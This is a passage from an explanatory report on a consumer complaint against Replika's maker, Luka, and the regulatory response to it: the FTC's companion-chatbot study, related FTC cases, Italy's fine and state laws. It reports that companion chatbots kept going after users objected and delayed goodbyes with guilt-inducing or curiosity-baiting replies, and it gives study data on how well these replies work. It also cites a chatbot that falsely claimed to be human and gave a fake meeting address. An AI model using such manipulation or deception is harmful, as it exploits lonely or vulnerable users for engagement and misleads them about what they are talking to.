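Of the reviewers, 177 said the chatbot persisted after they had objected. Others said it ignored their settings, including one who had chosen a "brother" so that it wouldn't flirt. Twenty-one reviewers identified themselves as minors. Luka has had an age gate since 2023, according to an editor's note in Rödder's interview, so most of these reviews are probably little help in judging how well it works.

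The complaints rose around September 2022, when Luka enabled avatars to send selfies, and peaked in December, when it added erotic selfies from male avatars. (The paper gives the peak as December 2023, which is after its data end, but its timeline shows 2022.) They fell sharply after Luka restricted sexual features in early 2023. Media coverage may have affected what people chose to write about, so the timing doesn't prove that Luka's changes caused the rise and fall. But it suggests that Luka had considerable control over the behaviour, which makes Kuyda's remark that a company can't account for everything in a chat less persuasive here.

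### Replies that delay a goodbye

The clearest evidence on manipulative design comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), which tested how six companion apps responded when a user tried to leave. The researchers ran 200 short conversations with each app, using an AI model to write the user's side. After four exchanges, the model said goodbye, and the researchers classified the app's reply. They created a new Replika profile for each conversation with that app.

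Replika's reply was manipulative in 62 of the 200 conversations, or 31%. The figures for the other apps ranged from zero for Flourish, a wellness app, to 59% for PolyBuzz. The average for all the apps except Flourish was 37.4%. In a typical manipulative reply, the chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something they would miss or suggested that it would suffer alone. Because such replies came after only four exchanges with a new user, the researchers concluded that they were part of the apps' default behaviour.

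To test whether these replies work, the researchers ran an experiment with 1,161 adults and their own chatbot, built on GPT-4. Participants talked to it for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye. Some got a polite farewell, and others got one of five manipulative replies modelled on those from the apps. All five kept people talking longer. The most effective was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who received it sent 3.6 more messages on average and stayed for about 98 seconds, compared with 0.23 messages and 16 seconds after the polite farewell.

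The researchers summarise the effect as up to 14 times more engagement. The ratio is so large because people who got a polite farewell barely continued at all, and the extra time was less than a minute and a half. The experiment used the researchers' chatbot, so it does not show how much longer Replika's users stay. It does show that such replies cause people to stay, and the test of the apps shows that Replika used similar ones. Luka's records could show whether they have the same effect on its customers.

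Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger led some people to answer back. People did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of those who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, which supports the claim of manipulative design better than increased use alone would. A follow-up experiment found that "one more thing" worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so the tactic does not depend on a long attachment. The groups could therefore object to it without first proving that users were emotionally dependent.

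In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies, or a neutral goodbye, from a fictional company's app. They judged all five replies more manipulative than the neutral one. The needy and coercive replies made them more inclined to abandon the app and to think the company deserved to be sued. The "one more thing" reply had neither effect, even though it had been the most effective at keeping people in the conversation.

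This is a problem for Kuyda's view that the industry should set its own standards, because companies have little commercial reason to give up a tactic that works and doesn't drive customers away. De Freitas told Karpas that regulators might want to define which of these less noticeable tactics are acceptable. Flourish's result shows that a company can make a companion app without them, but Flourish is a public benefit corporation and was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras at the time.

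## What regulators did after the filing

### No public case against Luka

No FTC lawsuit, settlement or order against Luka had become public by early December 2026, although some websites report a settlement. Three private groups filed the complaint, as the Tech Justice Law Project announced that week, but some websites wrongly present it as the FTC's own.

The FTC may still be investigating in private. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. The New York Post, which broke the story, said the inquiry had been under way for months, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that two weeks later the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each, covering marketing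 materials as well as security incidents. Neither report names Luka, and the inquiry followed incidents in which AI systems hacked websites, which have little to do with companion apps. But it shows that the FTC can work on a case for months before anyone outside hears of it. After 22 months without news, it is more likely that Luka has not been a priority, though this is a guess.

### The study of companion chatbots

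In September 2025 the FTC's commissioners voted 3-0 to begin a 6(b) study of Luka's industry. This kind of study compels companies to supply information but has no specific law enforcement purpose. The FTC sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies (the maker of Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

Luka was not on the list. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that the agency had picked the companies "very selectively" so that the study would not last forever. Replika's adults-only policy may also have counted against including it, since Holyoak (2025) wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that she had encouraged the study because of reports of chatbots' alarming exchanges with young users. Luka's omission did not mean that the FTC had cleared it of wrongdoing.

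The seven companies had 45 days to respond, and most of the questions covered the period since January 2022. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* asked for each materially different advert and the ages and interests of the people it targeted. It also asked what the companies had claimed about characters presented as licensed professionals, which age checks they had considered and why they had rejected any, and how they decided how much sexual conversation to allow.

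Other questions covered design practices similar to those the groups had alleged. The companies had to explain how they made money from their chatbots, including any connection they had drawn between revenue and the time people spent chatting. They had to describe features likely to make conversations longer or more frequent, and hand over relevant research, including A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users. The FTC counted "extended or excessive use" as a possible source of harm. Its definition of a chatbot's output included messages sent outside the app to bring a user back.

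Luka did not receive the order, though its answers could have settled several of the disputed facts. Even a damning report on Character.AI would not show how Luka sold subscriptions. The order's questions also do not mention invented testimonials. The study may still help to show how common heavy use is, which interviews and forum posts cannot do, because each company had to report the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles of daily minutes per user, by age group. But the FTC will publish confidential business information only in aggregated or anonymous form.

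The age breakdown includes users aged 25 and over, so the FTC should have data on adults even though it announced the study as one about children. Two US senators, Scott and Gillibrand (2026), asked the FTC to examine the effects on older people at risk. They cited a man who had trouble concentrating after a stroke, whose AI companion repeatedly told him it was a real person and gave him a fake address where they could meet. This concern may be more relevant to Replika than the focus on teenagers, if Kuyda is right that many of its users are over 40.

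No report had appeared by early December 2026. Ferguson told MLex in June that such studies usually take about five years, but that he expected this one "sometime next year". The Tech Justice Law Project, one of the three complainants, called the inquiry "a welcome step" when it began.

Meador (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, wrote that chatbots "are products like any other" and that the FTC should not hesitate to act if later law enforcement inquiries showed violations. Ferguson was more cautious about enforcement in the MLex interview, saying, "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement." He planned to use existing law on deception, unfairness and false advertising, and said the companies' answers would help the agency judge what consumers expect from chatbots. Waiting for those answers makes much more sense before bringing a case about emotional dependence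 than before asking whether the customers in an advert exist.

### Ferguson on emotional harm

Ferguson had set out his doubts about emotional harm as a legal category before he became chairman. In a September 2024 report on social media and video streaming, FTC staff argued that targeted adverts could cause extreme harm, including emotional distress. Ferguson (2024) disagreed with that claim in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. One of his examples was a person with an eating disorder who searches for diet advice and then sees adverts for diets. He accepted that adverts can remind people of something painful, but thought any line between lawful and unlawful ones would be arbitrary. He wrote that regulators "should avoid creating categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses".

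He also pointed out that US courts seldom compensate people for psychological injury. They generally require an objectively extreme injury and conduct that was intended to cause it or could be expected to cause it in a typical person.

Ferguson was writing about adverts, not chatbots, and the groups could reasonably answer that a diet advert upsets someone by accident, whereas they accuse Luka of deliberately creating an attachment and then selling to the person who has it. But Ferguson also objected to the report's criticism of companies that use AI to favour engaging content. He described this practice as predicting what people want to see, and Luka could defend an affectionate chatbot in the same way. An FTC led by Ferguson is therefore unlikely to accept dependence alone as an injury.

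His views on minors are more favourable to the groups. He called targeted advertising to children and teenagers "another matter entirely", and wrote that children's online privacy should rest on more than "an unverified birthdate". Replika's users only have to state their age, so the allegation about adverts aimed at teenagers may interest him more than the one about lonely adults.

### The Snap referral

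Twelve days before the groups filed, the FTC had sent the Justice Department a complaint alleging that My AI, the chatbot Snap had built into Snapchat, posed risks to young users. The investigation began as a check on whether Snap was obeying a 2014 settlement, according to the FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025). The agency said it had "reason to believe" that Snap was breaking the law or about to, but gave no details, according to *Federal Trade Commission Refers Complaint to the Justice Department* (2025) by the privacy group EPIC.

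Bloomberg Law's *FTC Refers Snap Case Over AI Chatbot to Justice Department* (2025) reports that all three Democratic commissioners voted for the referral. Ferguson, a Republican, did not take part in the closed meeting, which he called "farcical". He wrote that the complaint misapplied Section 5 and conflicted directly with the First Amendment, and promised a fuller statement if the Justice Department filed it. President Trump made him chairman four days after the vote. No public lawsuit over My AI appears to have followed, and in September 2025 the FTC included Snap in its study.

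The Snap complaint is still secret, so outsiders cannot compare its legal argument with the one against Luka. The change of leadership was still bad for the groups, because by the time they filed, the agency's new chairman had just opposed a chatbot case on constitutional grounds. His objection would matter most to the allegations about what Replika's chatbots write to users, and least to those about false advertising.

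### The Sendit case

The FTC's case against Sendit, announced in September 2025, is more encouraging for the groups. Sendit is an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers. The FTC alleged that its maker, Iconic Hearts, sent users provocative messages that no real person had written, then sold them memberships that would supposedly reveal the sender.

The sales method resembles Luka's alleged use of blurred images. The FTC, already under Ferguson, was willing to treat the sales method as deceptive and did not need to show that anyone was emotionally dependent on the app.

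The Sendit case differs from the Replika complaint in two important ways. Sendit's customers allegedly paid to learn who had sent them messages that were fake and had no sender, whereas a Replika subscriber who pays to see a blurred picture presumably gets to see it. The FTC also accused Iconic Hearts of breaking laws on children's privacy and online subscriptions, so its case did not rest on Section 5 alone. The Sendit case helps the groups most if they present the blurred images as deceptive rather than unfair.

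### Rytr and the warning letters

Rytr sold an AI writing tool with a feature for producing reviews and testimonials. In 2024 the FTC alleged that the tool invented specific details that users had not supplied, so any published review would almost certainly be false. The FTC called this deceptive because Rytr gave subscribers the means to mislead others, and unfair because the service was likely to fill the market with fake reviews. The commissioners approved a final order 3 to 2, over dissents from Ferguson and Holyoak.

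MLex reported that the FTC, led by Ferguson, set the order aside in December 2025, saying the case had unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC sent its warning letters about fake reviews the same month.

These decisions are compatible. Rytr supplied a tool that other people might misuse, while the rule on reviews covers businesses that create or use false testimonials themselves. The groups accuse Luka of running invented testimonials in its own adverts, so the Rytr reversal does little to protect it from that charge. The reversal could help Luka against the allegations about design, because it suggests that the commissioners will be sceptical of an unfairness case against an AI product when the harm is hard to define.

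Most of the AI cases the FTC has kept are about false claims. MLex cites a settlement with Workado over the accuracy of its detector for AI-written text, and a final order against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The DoNotPay case is a useful precedent for the groups, who say Luka presented a chatbot as a substitute for a therapist. They would still have to point to adverts that made that claim.

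### Italy's fine

The Garante is the only regulator known to have penalised Luka. It blocked Replika's use of Italian data in February 2023 and announced a €5 million fine in May 2025. It found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for processing users' data when the block began, and that its privacy policy was inadequate. Luka also had no way of checking ages at that time, although it said minors could not use the app. The Garante found that the age checks Luka later introduced were still deficient, and ordered it to make its data processing lawful. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) treats age verification as the most immediate test for companion apps after the decision.

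The findings support the groups' criticism of the age gate and, to a lesser extent, Billen's accusation that Luka exploits personal data. They do not establish that Luka's adverts misled anyone or that Replika made users dependent. European data protection law requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data even if no one has been harmed, and the FTC has no equivalent general rule to enforce. But the FTC could treat the Garante's decision as evidence about how Luka ran its age checks.

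When it announced the fine, the Garante also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trains the AI model behind Replika. It asked what kinds of data Luka uses, how Luka assesses the risks, and whether it anonymises the data or replaces identifying details. No result of that inquiry is publicly known, and it is unclear whether Luka appealed against the fine or paid it.

### Letters from senators and state attorneys general

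In April 2025, US Senators Alex Padilla and Peter Welch also wrote to Luka, Character Technologies and Chai Research, the maker of another companion app. They were worried that young users would confide thoughts of self-harm to chatbots that were not equipped to handle them. They asked what safety measures the companies had, what research they had done on whether those measures worked, and what data they used for training.

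In August 2025, 44 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to a dozen AI companies, listing Luka and Replika separately, about sexual conversations between chatbots and children. "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it," they warned. In December, 42 attorneys general wrote to Luka and other companies about chatbots that flatter users or encourage their delusions. This time they asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to specific safeguards, including independent audits.

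No public reply from Luka to any of these letters has surfaced. It may have answered privately, and it had no legal duty to answer. The attorneys general can also sue, because each state has its own consumer protection law. Curi reported that in October 2026 a group of them used such laws to sue OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. They could bring a similar case over Replika's adverts without waiting for the FTC.

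### State companion laws

Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, and those in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The details differ, but legislators have focused on telling users that they are talking to AI, protecting minors, responding to crises and stopping chatbots from posing as licensed professionals.

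New York's law took effect in November 2025. It applies to AI systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters, a description that fits Replika closely. Luka must tell users at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours if it continues, that they are not communicating with a human. The company must also have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

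California's legislature passed SB 243 on the day the FTC announced its study, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) described the bill as the first in any state to require specific safety protocols for AI companions. An operator must disclose that its chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it human. It also cannot let the chatbot talk to users unless it has a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, which it must publish.

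SB 243 gives more protection to users whom the operator knows to be minors. The operator must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing them sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. If Luka's system for spotting users who mention being underage works, the company will sometimes know that a user is a minor, and these duties will then apply. A teenager who enters a false birthday and never mentions school may get no extra protection.

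Few of the practices in the complaint fall under either law. The disclosure rules address the allegation that users forget they are talking to a machine, but Kuyda says Replika already tells them. The rules on suicidal thoughts are a response to some of the worst conversations Replika users have reported. Neither law bars a chatbot from sending an adult affectionate messages soon after sign-up, or from offering a subscription during an intimate conversation. California's legislators considered requiring operators to prevent reward schemes that encourage excessive use, which would have come much closer to the groups' concerns, but dropped the provision before passing the bill. General consumer law still governs false health claims and invented testimonials.

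Neither state is publicly known to have enforced its law against Luka. In California, as Mills notes, users can also sue without waiting for a regulator. They can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But they must show that the operator injured them by breaking one of the law's specific duties, so an adult would not have a claim just because they regretted paying to see a blurred picture.
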